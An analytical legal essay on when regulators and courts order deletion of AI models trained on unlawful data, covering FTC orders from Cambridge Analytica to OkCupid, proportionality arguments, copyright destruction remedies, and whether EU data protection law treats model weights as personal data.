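### X-Mode and de-identification

The data broker X-Mode sold precise phone location data that buyers could have used to see who had visited a clinic or a place of worship. Its settlement with the FTC became final on 12 April 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Finalizes Settlement Banning X-Mode Sensitive Data Sales* (2024). The settlement treated the data and the models differently.

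The FTC's *Decision and Order* required X-Mode and its successor, Outlogic, to delete the location data they had collected without people's express consent, unless they obtained consent, removed the data's connection to sensitive places or de-identified it. They could also keep some data for security and fraud prevention. The order defines de-identified information as information that cannot reasonably identify a particular person or be linked to one, directly or indirectly. At a minimum, the companies must also have technical safeguards that prohibit re-identification, business processes that forbid it, including by customers, and processes that prevent inadvertent release of the de-identified information. They must not try to re-identify anyone themselves.

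The definition requires both that the data cannot reasonably identify anyone and that four steps are taken towards that result. Only the steps are easy for an inspector to check. An inspector can confirm that a customer contract bans re-identification, but a buyer with a list of home addresses may still be able to work out whose phone spends every night at one of them. Unlike HIPAA's expert determination rule, X-Mode's order requires no expert and no test on the data. The closest it comes to a numerical limit is in its definition of location data, which excludes coarse areas such as a zip code, or a census block with a radius of at least 1,850 feet.

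The X-Mode order bans the company from using or selling data about sensitive locations, but lets it convert such data into something that is no longer location data. While the settlement was open for comment, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected that the order would set no limits on the converted data. CDT (2024) asked the FTC to remove this exception and leave it out of future orders. The same concern applies to the option of keeping old data. If a company turns a record of visits to a cancer clinic into a label that marks someone as probably ill, the label still reveals sensitive health information even though it contains no coordinates.

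The order gave X-Mode no such choice about its models. It had 90 days to delete all "Data Products", meaning any model, algorithm or derived data in its custody or control that it had developed using the old location data, including audience segments (groups of people whom advertisers want to reach). The FTC's announcement reads as though consent or de-identification could save these products too, but the deletion clause contains no such option. De-identifying the data in 2024 would not have changed the fact that X-Mode had built its models with the original data.

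X-Mode also had to tell customers who had received the old data in the previous three years that the FTC required the data to be deleted, de-identified or made non-sensitive. It had to send the agency copies of those notices under penalty of perjury. This only partly addressed the data that customers still held, because they had not signed the settlement and the notice did not mention models they might have trained on the data.

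### What companies had to hand over

The following table sets out the wording on models in five deletion orders, leaving aside material that a company must keep for legal reasons.

| Order | Models covered | Time to delete them | Proof required | Way to keep a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Algorithms or equations that originated from the app's data | 10 days | Sworn statement | None |
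| Everalbum (2021) | Models that used any Ever user's biometric data | 90 days | Sworn statement | None |
| Kurbo/WW (2022) | Models that used children's data from the app | 90 days | Sworn statement | None |
| Ring (2023) | Models that Ring can reasonably identify as products of annotated videos from before March 2018 | 90 days | Sworn statement | Chief executive certifies that deletion is technically infeasible |
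| X-Mode (2024) | Models that used location data collected without express consent | 90 days | Written statement | None; the alternatives apply only to the data |

The orders require nearly the same proof each time. X-Mode's deletion clause omits the words "under penalty of perjury" and refers to the record-keeping provision, which may be a drafting slip. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), WW's statement about the data also had to describe how it had notified parents and for how many accounts. The number of accounts helps the FTC judge whether WW contacted enough families, but it gives no information about the models.

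The FTC's order against Everalbum required a sworn report after one year describing "in detail" whether and how the company had complied with each provision. Everalbum changed its name to Paravision in September 2021 and stayed in the face recognition business, selling to companies and governments. Its report, dated 5 May 2022, covered deletion in one sentence, which stated that the company had submitted its statements on time, "confirming it deleted the data required" under all three parts of the clause. One of those parts concerned models, but the report does not list them, give their number or describe how the company deleted them.

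Elsewhere in the report, the company declared that the technology it was then selling had not been trained on anything from the Ever app. It listed its sources as public datasets, its own employees and outside suppliers who had to obtain consent. This is useful because it covers the models customers were using. But a reader cannot tell whether Paravision's engineers had used an Ever-trained model to sort or label the new images before deleting that model. The report gives far more evidence that employees had received the order, including an appendix of more than 30 individual acknowledgements, most of them with an exact date.

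The FTC may have seen more evidence than is public. Everalbum had to keep all records needed to demonstrate full compliance, produce records for inspection within ten days of a request, and let the FTC interview any willing employee. FTC staff could also pose as customers. A published report cannot show whether they used these powers, so the Paravision file is evidence of what the order required the company to disclose, but perhaps not of everything the FTC checked.

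An oath has some value even without an inspection, because the person who signs it risks prosecution, and a careful lawyer will want to see deletion logs before letting a chief executive take that risk. But it mainly deters lying. Suppose an engineer copied a face recognition model to a test server in 2019 and then left the company. Two years later the chief executive asks every team to delete its copies, receives confirmation from all of them and honestly swears that the model is gone, but the copy is still on the test server. To find it, an outside checker with access to the company's systems would have to search the servers.

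The FTC's order against Ring required the company to hire independent assessors to examine its privacy and security programme at the start and then every two years. But the order required only Ring's own sworn statement that it had deleted the models.

### The change of course in 2026

On 30 March 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with the dating service OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. The FTC alleged that OkCupid had given an unrelated company access to nearly three million user photos, along with location and other data, against its own privacy policy. The company, Clarifai, trained face recognition models on the photos. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai, and OkCupid put no restrictions on how Clarifai could use the photos.

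The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) prohibits OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting how they handle personal information and what their privacy controls do. The companies must keep records and file a sworn compliance report after a year. The order does not require them to delete anything, though a few years earlier the same facts would probably have led to a deletion order. Clarifai is not a party to the order.

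Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reported that Clarifai had deleted the photos and certified to the FTC on 7 April that the data was gone. On 16 April, Clarifai told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models built with the photos, and that nobody else had received them from Clarifai. The text of the settlement order did not require these deletions, although the timing might suggest that it did. Reuters did not explain why Clarifai sent the FTC a certificate.

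The assurance about the models is weaker than the sworn statements in the earlier cases. As Reuters described it, the certificate to the FTC covered the data, while the claim about models went to a politician's office. The phrase "any models" gives no number, and Clarifai did not respond when Reuters asked how many models it had deleted and how long it had used them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* added that nobody outside knew whether the models survived in some form, for example through licences to other companies or in later models derived from them. Clarifai may also have lost little through the deletion. It had obtained the photos in 2014, and a face recognition model from that period would probably have been obsolete by 2026, although the company could have reused the photos to train newer ones.

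Hughes and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that, on the day of the settlement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador told a privacy conference that deleting data and algorithms is among the remedies that "are viewed as the more extreme measures". Meador also said that all options were still available and that a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem". Still, the agency's recent practice pointed away from deletion. Hughes and Whitford noted that a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy had not required any deletion either.

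The FTC used the remedy most often under Lina Khan, who chaired it from 2021 to 2025, and Hughes and Whitford associate the remedy with her. But it began under her Republican predecessor, Joseph Simons, who was chairman at the time of the Cambridge Analytica order and the proposed Everalbum settlement. The commissioners voted 5 to 0 to refer the Kurbo case to the Justice Department. Support had fallen by 2024, when the commissioners approved the X-Mode order 3 to 0, with the two Republicans, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, not participating. Ferguson was chairman when the FTC settled with OkCupid.

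The earlier orders remain binding unless the agency or a court changes them. Everalbum's order runs until at least May 2041, and by then the company may have no one left who remembers which models it deleted.

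## When is deleting a whole model out of proportion?

Under the FTC's early orders, a company had to delete any model it had developed "in whole or in part" from unlawful data, however small the part. Everalbum therefore had to delete the face recognition models it had built with its customers' photos. Under the same wording, the developer of a general-purpose language model would have to delete it if even one web page in the training data had been unlawfully obtained. The companies either settled or, like Cambridge Analytica, never answered the complaint, so no judge had to resolve a dispute over whether the rule was fair.

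### The case for a strict rule

The commissioners who promoted the remedy started from the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. In *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2021), on the FTC's settlement with Everalbum, Chopra wrote that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He called this a course correction, because in 2019 the agency had let Google and Facebook keep technology they had improved with unlawfully obtained data. In *Algorithms and Economic Justice*, Commissioner Slaughter told companies that collecting data illegally to train models is "not worth it".

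Everalbum paid no fine, so an order to delete only the photos would have left it with most of what it gained by deceiving people. A large enough fine might deter companies just as well, but someone would have to decide what a deceived customer's photo is worth, which isn't necessary when an agency orders deletion.

Deletion also stops harm that would continue after a payment. The law professor Tiffany Li uses the term "algorithmic shadow" for the influence that data still has on a model after the company deletes the data. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, accepts this point and adds that a model can not only repeat what it learned from people's data but also infer private facts, such as an illness or a religion, about people who were never in the data. A company can also use an old model to help train the next one.

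There is little evidence that the remedy deters anyone. According to JD Supra's *FTC Settles with Everalbum Over Misuse*, Everalbum, by then trading as Paravision, said in response to the settlement that its most recent model used none of the Ever app's data. Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision* reports that the company said it had already deleted the data and algorithms. If so, the order took away only models that Paravision had replaced, although the company still had to pay for replacing them.

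### The "no bad bytes" objection

Wilf-Townsend, who teaches law at Georgetown, calls the FTC's wording a "no bad bytes" rule. Under such a rule, a model must be deleted if any of the data used to build it was unlawful, regardless of how much that data contributed, whether the company knew about it or what harm the model does.

He argues that the FTC's word for the remedy, disgorgement, does not support such a rule. In ordinary disgorgement, a wrongdoer hands over the net profit attributable to the wrong. The claimant must offer evidence for at least a reasonable approximation of that profit, and a judge excludes gains too remote from the wrong. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) gives the example of an embezzler who takes $100,000 from an employer and buys property that rises in value to $150,000. The employer may be able to claim the whole property, because the stolen money paid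 for all of it.

Deleting a whole model is easier to justify when it was built almost entirely on unlawful data, as Wilf-Townsend thinks the Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum models probably were. A large language model may depend very little on any one unlawful source. GPT-4 reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens, and he estimates that the complete works of Shakespeare would make up about 0.000009% of them. Even if using those works had been unlawful, GPT-4's ability to write software or translate a contract would depend very little on them. At the same ratio of tokens to words, a 500-word blog post would make up about five billionths of one percent of the training data.

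Suppose a model is worth V and a share s of that value comes from the unlawful data. Disgorgement would take s × V and deletion takes V, so deletion takes 1/s times as much. If the share is 80%, deletion takes 1.25 times the gain, which is hardly excessive, but if it is 0.01%, deletion takes 10,000 times the gain. The formula overstates the loss when the developer can retrain, because the developer then loses only the cost of retraining and its sales in the meantime. Lee argues that when tainted data adds little, the fair comparison is with the model the developer would have trained without it, and that the FTC's rule compares only with having no model at all.

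Disproportion matters most once private parties can ask for deletion. If a writer lost $100 when a developer used her blog post, and retraining the model would cost $100 million, even a 1% chance of a deletion order has an expected cost of $1 million to the developer. The developer would therefore pay the writer far more than she lost to settle the claim. An agency can decline to use such a threat, but a private claimant has little reason for restraint. Wilf-Townsend also expects developers to hold back from building useful models if one stray document could lead to the deletion of a whole model.

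Some supporters of model deletion like it because it is harsh. Wilf-Townsend agrees that a penalty should exceed the harm when many offenders escape. If regulators catch one offender in ten, the penalty should be ten times the harm. But calculating that penalty requires an estimate of the harm, and the "no bad bytes" rule doesn't include one.

### Wilf-Townsend's test on two models

When he wrote, no court had ruled on when to delete a model. The statutes litigants had relied on give judges wide discretion, so he based his test on equity, the branch of law in which judges decide whether fairness calls for an order such as an injunction.

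A judge would first roughly estimate what the model is worth and how much of that value comes from the unlawful data. If most of it does, deletion will usually be appropriate. If not, the judge would consider how blameworthy the developer was, compare the hardship each side would suffer, and look for a narrower order that would be good enough.

Deletion would be proportionate if a company trained a face recognition model on eight million photos from customers it deceived, knowing that it was breaking its promises to them, and two million photos from public collections. Competitors can get the public photos too, so the model's commercial value would lie mainly in the customers' photos, and a judge could see this without a precise figure. Filtering the model's outputs would not help, because the company should not have used the customers' photos at all. In a private lawsuit, the company could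 still offer to pay the customers for permission to keep the model. A public agency can't properly sell such permission, so Wilf-Townsend advises agencies to check that they are not destroying something valuable for no good reason.

Suppose a developer buys training text from a supplier who assures it that everything is lawful. After spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training, the developer learns that 500 posts came from a private forum. The posts contribute a negligible share of the model's value, and the developer acted in good faith. For the hardship comparison, Wilf-Townsend uses cases about landowners who unknowingly built slightly over a neighbour's boundary. When the intrusion was small and removing it would be expensive, courts usually let the building stand and made its owner pay the neighbour. Similarly, someone who mistakenly makes something from another person's timber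 can often keep it and pay for the timber. On that reasoning, the forum's members would receive money and the developer would keep the model.

The answer would change if the model disclosed members' medical details and nobody could stop it. Even a very small amount of data could then justify deletion, because the harm would be serious and continuing. The answer would also change if the developer had ignored warnings. Wilf-Townsend mentions the FTC's allegation that Amazon repeatedly discovered over the years that it had not deleted Alexa users' location data, and failed each time to fix the problem. Judges are much more willing to order removal against people who knew what they were doing. In the case of the woman whose phone number a chatbot gives out, Wilf-Townsend's test would not normally lead to deletion of the model, but it would require the developer to do something effective about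 the leak.

The narrower orders he lists include further training, output filters and machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data without retraining the whole model. A judge could also charge the developer a fee every time the model produces something too close to the plaintiff's work, and set it above the plaintiff's loss to give the developer a reason to prevent such outputs. These options need supervision. Someone has to decide whether a text that is 80% identical triggers the fee, and the judge may have to accept compliance that is only probable. Deletion might sometimes be the better order because it is easier to administer.

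Value is harder to estimate in cases between the two examples. Lee's example is CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' legal assistant, whose developers fine-tuned GPT-4 with more than 30,000 legal questions. Those questions were a tiny amount of data compared with GPT-4's training data, yet they probably account for much of what lawyers pay for. If somebody had collected them unlawfully, a judge could order the deletion of the legal version and leave GPT-4 alone. Often, though, experts will disagree about value. Margot Kaminski, reviewing both articles for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new scholarship, objects that this could undo a central benefit of deletion, which was to avoid valuation. She is right about the middle cases, but a rough figure is enough at the extremes.

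Another proposal, from an article on the legal analysis site Lawfare, is to make the offender publish the wrongfully obtained data instead of deleting anything. The article argued that deletion punishes society by throwing away useful data and research. Publication might work for industrial measurements, but publishing children's voice recordings or a list of clinic visits would repeat the original harm on a much larger scale.

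### Deleting a model for its origin or for its behaviour

Wilf-Townsend's factors best fit cases about training data, where an authority may order deletion because a company made the model unlawfully, even if the model has never hurt anyone. Lee points out that regulators and litigants now also seek deletion because a model harms people in use, and an authority may order it for that reason even if every training record was lawful.

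Deleting a model because of where its data came from follows the principle behind disgorgement. Lee compares deleting one because of how it behaves to a product recall. Regulators can recall a car without showing that the manufacturer broke any rule, but they need a pattern of failures in ordinary use. They can also choose a lighter step, such as a warning or a repair, before taking the product off the market. Amazon developed a hiring tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Its engineers corrected for that word but could not be sure the tool would not discriminate in other ways, and Amazon scrapped it. Such a tool is a good candidate for deletion wherever its data came from, because it had only one purpose and could not be relied on for it.

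The order against Rite Aid, the pharmacy chain, was odd because the FTC's complaint was mainly about how the company used its system, while the order's deletion clause was about the system's origin. Rite Aid had bought the system from outside suppliers and did not build models as a business, so Lee thinks the clause placed little burden on it. Some of the harm came from managers who chose which shops to monitor and from staff who overreacted to alerts, and deleting a model would not have corrected either problem.

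Deleting a model because of how it behaves can also harm people who did nothing wrong. One language model may power both a biased hiring tool and a harmless program that summarises e-mail, and deleting it would break both. An order banning its use in hiring would be enough. Wilf-Townsend notes that once a developer has published a model's weights, an order against the developer does not bind the thousands of others who hold copies.

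A developer offering approximate compliance therefore has to know whether the complaint is about the model's behaviour or the origin of its training data. If it is about behaviour, a filter that reduces harmful outputs from one in five to one in ten thousand is relevant, and the dispute is about the harmful outputs that remain. If it is about origin, the filter doesn't address the complaint. The developer would have to show that it took care and that the unlawful data contributed little, or retrain the model without that data. The developer of a chatbot that leaks unlawfully collected phone numbers could face both complaints.

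### Copyright

Section 503(b) of the US Copyright Act lets a court order "the destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies and of articles that can be used to reproduce them. This power may extend to AI models, though Congress wrote the clause long before language models existed. The New York Times invoked it in its December 2023 suit against OpenAI, asking the court to destroy all GPT models and training sets that incorporate its articles. Wilf-Townsend quotes a count by the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson, who found that four of the 16 generative AI copyright complaints in early 2024 explicitly asked for models to be destroyed.

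Unlike the FTC's wording, which depends on where a model came from, the clause about articles depends on what the object can do. A model that has memorised a novel and can print it out may well be an article for reproducing copies. That is harder to argue for a model that was trained on the novel but cannot reproduce any of it, even if the training was unlawful. Tests for memorised text therefore matter more here than in the FTC cases. A positive result is strong evidence of memorisation, but a negative result shows only that the tester's prompts did not work.

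Wilf-Townsend also observes that a model's weights can contain complete or nearly complete copies of parts of the training data. If a court accepted that description, the model would be an infringing copy as well as a means of making more, and an output filter would not remove that copy. If a court instead treated the weights as statistics that sometimes generate a familiar text, a filter that reliably blocked the text would resolve most of the complaint.

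Even then the judge does not have to order destruction, because the statute uses the word "may". Under the usual American test for a permanent injunction, the plaintiff must show an injury that cannot be undone and that money would not adequately compensate. The judge then compares the hardship to each side and considers the public interest. An author whose one novel was memorised would struggle to show that only destroying a widely used model could protect the book, when a fee or a filter might be enough. A publisher with millions of articles in the training data, many of which the model can recite, has a stronger claim. Whether it is strong enough depends partly on how well the narrower measures work.

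### Does a narrower remedy reward mixing?

A developer could exploit any test based on the share of training data that is unlawful by adding lawful data. The face recognition company above used eight million unlawful photos out of ten million, or 80%. If it added 790 million lawful photos, the share would fall to 1%, but the company would have deceived just as many people. The FDA forbids food manufacturers to mix contaminated food with clean food to lower the level of insect fragments, and a court should be just as suspicious of a diluted training set.

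Wilf-Townsend's test partly addresses this, because a developer that dilutes on purpose is a conscious wrongdoer, and a court could still order deletion despite the small share. But intent is hard to prove, and many developers get their data from suppliers. The test favours a developer that relied on a supplier's assurances, which gives developers a reason to collect assurances and ask no further questions. Courts could reduce that incentive by treating a failure to make reasonable checks as culpable in itself.

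A claimant's share of the training data also misleads judges when they look at one claim at a time. If 10,000 authors each contributed 0.005% of the data without consenting, each would lose because deleting the model would be out of proportion to their share, yet together they supplied half the data. Wilf-Townsend would have them sue together. His *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) warns that although the scale of AI tools makes it easier to combine claims, their personalised outputs make it harder. Authors whose books were in the same data set have similar claims, but people whose details a chatbot revealed in different conversations may not.

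Requiring a payment could remove much of the reward for mixing unlawful data with lawful data, without destroying the model. Suppose licensing the unlawful data would have cost $10 million, and one violator in five gets caught. Developers would gain on average by breaking the law unless the payment were at least $50 million. Adding more lawful data doesn't lower the licence price, so it wouldn't reduce the payment.

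Private plaintiffs may be able to seek payments, but the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation. In 2021 the Supreme Court also held, in *AMG Capital Management*, that the provision the FTC relied on for injunctions does not let it take back past profits. Wilf-Townsend thinks deletion orders survive that ruling because they govern future conduct and involve no money. Kaminski suggests that the commissioners may have been developing deletion orders to replace the tools they were losing. So in an FTC case, rejecting deletion as disproportionate can mean that the company pays nothing.

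If unlawful data has only slightly tainted a model, a delayed deletion order might work better than prompt deletion or none at all. Developers replace their leading models often, so the FTC could let a company keep the model until its next planned training run, then require it to leave out the unlawful data and delete the old version. The company would lose much less than under a 90-day deadline. It would also have to show that it had not used the old model's outputs to train the new one.

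## When does data protection law treat a trained model as free of personal data?

In Europe, a developer can avoid the argument about proportion if its model contains no personal data. The GDPR covers information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous information. If a chatbot's weights are personal data, the woman whose number it gives out can ask the developer to erase her from them. If the weights are anonymous, she can still object to the training data and the chatbot's answers, but she has no claim over the weights. A company that keeps a copy of the model needs a legal basis for doing so only if the weights are personal data.

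### Hamburg's view that language models store nobody's data

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), from Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI), takes the position most favorable to developers, that a large language model contains no personal data. Before training, software cuts every text into tokens, so that the name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The trained model stores numbers that express how likely "ller" is to follow "Mü" in a given context. The Court of Justice has found personal data in IP addresses, vehicle identification numbers and exam answers. According to the HmbBfDI, each of those points to a particular person or to something connected with one, while tokens and the learned relationships between them do not.

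On this view, it does not matter how easily someone could extract Mia Müller's details, because nothing in the model relates to her. The commissioner concluded that storing a language model is not processing of personal data, and that people's rights do not apply to the model itself, although they do apply during training and to a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The commissioner also concluded that unlawful training does not make it unlawful to use the model. The Danish authority had taken a similar position in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregate results.

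Bloomberg Tax, in *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024), called the Hamburg finding controversial, and the argument about tokens would also exempt an ordinary text file. None of the file's letter codes reveals anything about Mia Müller on its own, but the file is personal data because someone can read her details in the whole. The HmbBfDI also rejects a comparison with encryption, correctly noting that a key restores an encrypted text completely, whereas no key restores the complete training set from a model. But a person who asks for erasure cares about a few lines of the training set, and the Pythia models that Subramani and colleagues tested completed some such lines exactly.

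The HmbBfDI also argued, as a fallback, that extracting data takes expertise and money, may be a crime under German law, and leaves the attacker unable to tell real details from invented ones without the training data. The last point holds for a researcher measuring memorisation, but someone who wants to harass a woman can check her phone number by calling it. The HmbBfDI makes a stronger point when it says that a model can produce a true detail without having stored it. The experiment by Luo and colleagues, in which recovery fell to near zero once the prompts held few clues, supports this.

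### The threshold in Opinion 28/2024

In September 2024 the Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national authorities agree on a common reading of the GDPR, whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB answered that it does not, and that authorities have to decide case by case. Some models can never qualify, such as one fine-tuned on a person's recordings to mimic their voice. A model not designed to reveal personal data may still have some of it "absorbed" in its parameters. The EDPB added that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, which contradicts Hamburg's argument about tokens.

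For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that somebody could extract directly from it the personal data of any individual whose data was used in training must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that somebody could obtain that data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Authorities judge both by considering "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or another person.

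An output filter can only prevent people from extracting personal data through queries. An employee who copies the weights, or a hacker who steals them, can bypass the filter, so a developer cannot make a model anonymous by filtering alone.

Objective factors determine which means are reasonably likely to be used, including how the developer trained and released the model, what other information an attacker could get, and what the attack would cost. The EDPB wants authorities to consider people who were not meant to have the model. This test is broader than HIPAA's, under which the expert considers only an "anticipated recipient". An authority may still accept less testing for a model that only a company's employees can reach than for one open to the public.

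### What a developer has to show

The EDPB gives authorities a list of things to examine, which it calls neither exhaustive nor prescriptive.

| Evidence | What the authority looks for |
|---|---|
| Sources | Sensible selection criteria; exclusion of inappropriate sources |
| Preparation of the data | Filtering before training; whether the developer considered anonymous or pseudonymised data, and why it rejected them |
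| Training method | Steps against overfitting (learning the examples instead of the general pattern); privacy techniques |
| Outputs | Measures that make it harder to obtain personal data by querying |
| Audits | Code reviews and other checks that engineers built the model as planned |
| Attack tests | How many, how often and how good; whether they cover the known types of attack |
| Documentation | Risk assessments, the attackers the developer had in mind, who ran which tests and when, the results, and what it told users about remaining risks |

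Neither the presence nor the absence of any one item on the list decides whether a model is free of personal data. The strongest of the listed training methods is differential privacy, in which the developer adds random noise during training to put a mathematical limit on how much any single record can change the model. Attack tests give weaker assurance because, as the EDPB notes, a model that withstands known attacks has shown resistance only to those attacks.

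The CNIL, the French data protection authority, gives more practical advice in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), a how-to sheet on a subject covered in the recommendations it announced in July 2025 (CNIL, 2025). The CNIL expects developers to run attack tests in most cases. It lists warning signs that make the tests necessary, including names or exact addresses in the data, duplicated records, rare records, and a large number of parameters relative to the amount of data. One sign can be enough to require testing. In one of the CNIL's examples, a model predicts lung cancer from patients' location, medical history and habits. Some areas have few patients, so those patients' records are rare, and an attacker might work out from the model's scores which of them have cancer. A model with no warning signs may still have memorised some of its data.

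Under the CNIL's approach, developers should start with easy attacks and move to harder ones, but they can choose how much testing to do. Suppose a hospital takes a model pre-trained on public web text, fine-tunes it on pseudonymised medical reports, and finds that simple prompts extract personal data from the web text. The hospital can stop there, but then it has to assume that data from the medical reports can be extracted just as easily. Or it can run harder attacks, which may show that the reports are better protected.

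### The same data in different hands

In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice considered whether data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, put Banco Popular into resolution in 2017 and then invited the bank's shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each marked with a random code that only the Board could link to a person. Some commenters complained that the Board had never told them about Deloitte.

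According to the Court's press release, *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), coded data is not always personal data for everyone, because the coding may prevent others from identifying anyone. The Board still had to tell people about Deloitte, because that duty arose when it collected the comments, and it knew then who had written them.

Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, reads the judgment as confirming that the status of data depends on who holds it. The Court was not ruling on AI models, but its reasoning applies to them too. A developer that holds both the weights and the training data can find out what its model has memorised, while a shop that uses the model through a filtered interface may have no realistic way to do so. The CNIL had already allowed for this. If a company builds a non-anonymous model into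 a system whose users cannot reach the weights, and attack tests on the system show that the likelihood of extracting personal data is insignificant, use of that system may fall outside the GDPR. The GDPR still applies to the model and its developer.

Publishing the weights removes this protection. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) treat data as personal for the sender as well if the sender is reasonably likely to pass it on and nobody can rule out that the recipient could identify people. A developer that lets anyone download a model therefore has to consider whether the most capable person who might do so could identify people.

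The law firm VISCHER argues in *Language models with and without personal data* that the prompt is the means of identification, and that whether anyone is reasonably likely to enter it depends on the application. This reasoning supports treating a model that only translates weather reports as free of personal data. But the developer of a general chatbot cannot claim that prompts containing people's names are unlikely, since users routinely enter them.

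### Is "insignificant" a matter of degree?

The EDPB sets no numerical threshold for the likelihood of identification. Its 2026 draft guidelines, open for public comment until 30 October according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), state that the likelihood need not be zero. It can be insignificant because identification is impossible, would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, or is prohibited by law. Because the effort required is a matter of degree, the standard as written is too.

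The Court's language in the Deloitte case sounds stricter. In a passage quoted in PPC Land's *Court clarifies personal data definition in pseudonymized transfers*, the risk is insignificant where identification is "prohibited by law or impossible in practice". Stalla-Bourdillon, in *Between nuance and caution*, warns against using the judgment to build a test that disregards established methods of de-identification and statistical disclosure control. Those methods usually reduce a risk to a low level without eliminating it, so they would rarely satisfy a test that required impossibility.

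The stricter requirement comes from the words "any data subject", which apply the test to each person. Suppose a developer trains a model on data about 100 million people. When asked, the model gives out the phone numbers of 100 of them one time in five, and it reveals nothing about the rest. The average likelihood is one in five million, but for each of those 100 people it is 20%, so the model is not anonymous. The EDPB in effect limits the highest likelihood for any one person, and reporting the average does not show that a model meets that limit. The highest likelihood is likely to be far above the average, because models tend to memorise duplicated and unusual records first.

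Repeated queries also make extraction more likely. If a chatbot reveals the woman's phone number once in 10,000 attempts, a script that asks 10,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting it (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). Limiting how often one user can ask may therefore do as much for anonymity as further changes to the weights. The risk also depends on what the chatbot gives in its other 9,999 answers. In an EDPB example, someone infers the salaries of a large organisation's staff and gets one right without knowing which. The EDPB does not count this as identification. By the same reasoning, one real phone number might be safe if the other answers are invented numbers, but not if they are refusals.

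A developer also gets little help from arguing that attacks are unlikely. The EDPB cautions authorities against relying on an attacker's lack of motive and says they may have to consider rogue employees and cybercriminals. Authorities can generally assume that people obey the law, but evidence that nobody enforces a prohibition, or that people have broken it before in similar situations, can defeat that assumption. This weakens Hamburg's point that extraction may be a crime. A ban in a contract does not count as a legal prohibition, so a chatbot's terms of use would not be enough.

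Anonymous data can also become personal again if better techniques or newly available information make identification likely enough. The EDPB expects AI agents to make identification attacks cheaper and faster.

The "insignificant" standard allows some risk for each person, and a hospital's small internal model might well meet it. It is close to an absolute requirement for a general-purpose model trained on much of the web and open to everyone, because the developer must keep the risk insignificant for each of perhaps hundreds of millions of people, against anyone who tries to extract their data, even as techniques improve. Weights that meet the standard fall outside the GDPR entirely, but if cutting the chance of a leak from one in five to one in ten thousand is not enough, every duty still applies to them.

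### Who has to prove it

The developer bears most of the burden of showing that a model is anonymous. Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes whoever controls the processing responsible for demonstrating compliance, and the EDPB writes that a "mere assertion of anonymity" is not enough. Although an anonymous model is outside the GDPR, this duty still applies because the developer used personal data to train the model, so the GDPR covered the training and any attempt at anonymisation. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the developer's measures worked, it may find a breach of Article 5(2) without proving that the weights contain anyone's data.

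A complainant has a harder task if the developer's documents are in order. The EDPB offers developers a simplified assessment that ignores differences between attackers. A developer that passes it can safely treat its data as anonymous, but failing it does not prove conclusively that the data is personal. So the woman would have to show that someone could get her number by means they are reasonably likely to use.

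A person may have a screenshot of a chatbot giving out her number, but the model might have guessed it. The EDPB describes a test for cases where nobody can trace how an inference arose. It compares what two versions of the model reveal about her, one trained on the original data and one trained on the same data without her records. If both give her number, it did not come from her records, but if only the first does, that model relies on her data. Researchers use the same comparison with a retrained model to judge methods for removing data. It is just as expensive for a large model, she cannot run it herself, and the developer has little reason to.

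When the comparison is impossible, the EDPB lets a developer rely on a rebuttable presumption if it shows that the information could have come from general knowledge or from facts about the population at large. This might cover a work e-mail address made from a person's name and employer, but it would seldom cover a mobile number, because the digits can't be inferred from other facts about the owner.

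The CNIL accepts that a provider may not be at fault if it properly documented a sufficient analysis and an unforeseeable advance later makes it possible to extract personal data from the model, as long as the provider then handles the data breach correctly. The CNIL can still require it to retrain or withdraw the model if the incident and any breaches are serious enough. The model's status therefore depends on whether personal data can be extracted from it, even though the provider's liability depends largely on the care it took.

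### Models trained on unlawfully used data

Authorities can act on unlawful training whether or not the model counts as free of personal data. The EDPB lists a fine, a temporary limit on processing, and erasure of the unlawfully used part of the dataset as possible measures. If partial erasure is not possible, an authority may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. It has to weigh the gravity of the breach, the risk to people, the amount of data, and technical and financial feasibility. It may also consider that the developer could remedy the breach by retraining. This approach is much closer to Wilf-Townsend's test than to the FTC's wording.

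If a model was trained unlawfully and still contains personal data, the developer's later use of it is not automatically unlawful, but the unlawful training can count against the lawfulness of that use. A company that obtains the model from the developer should check where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* notes that this check would take considerable effort, because the company would have to examine training that someone else carried out.

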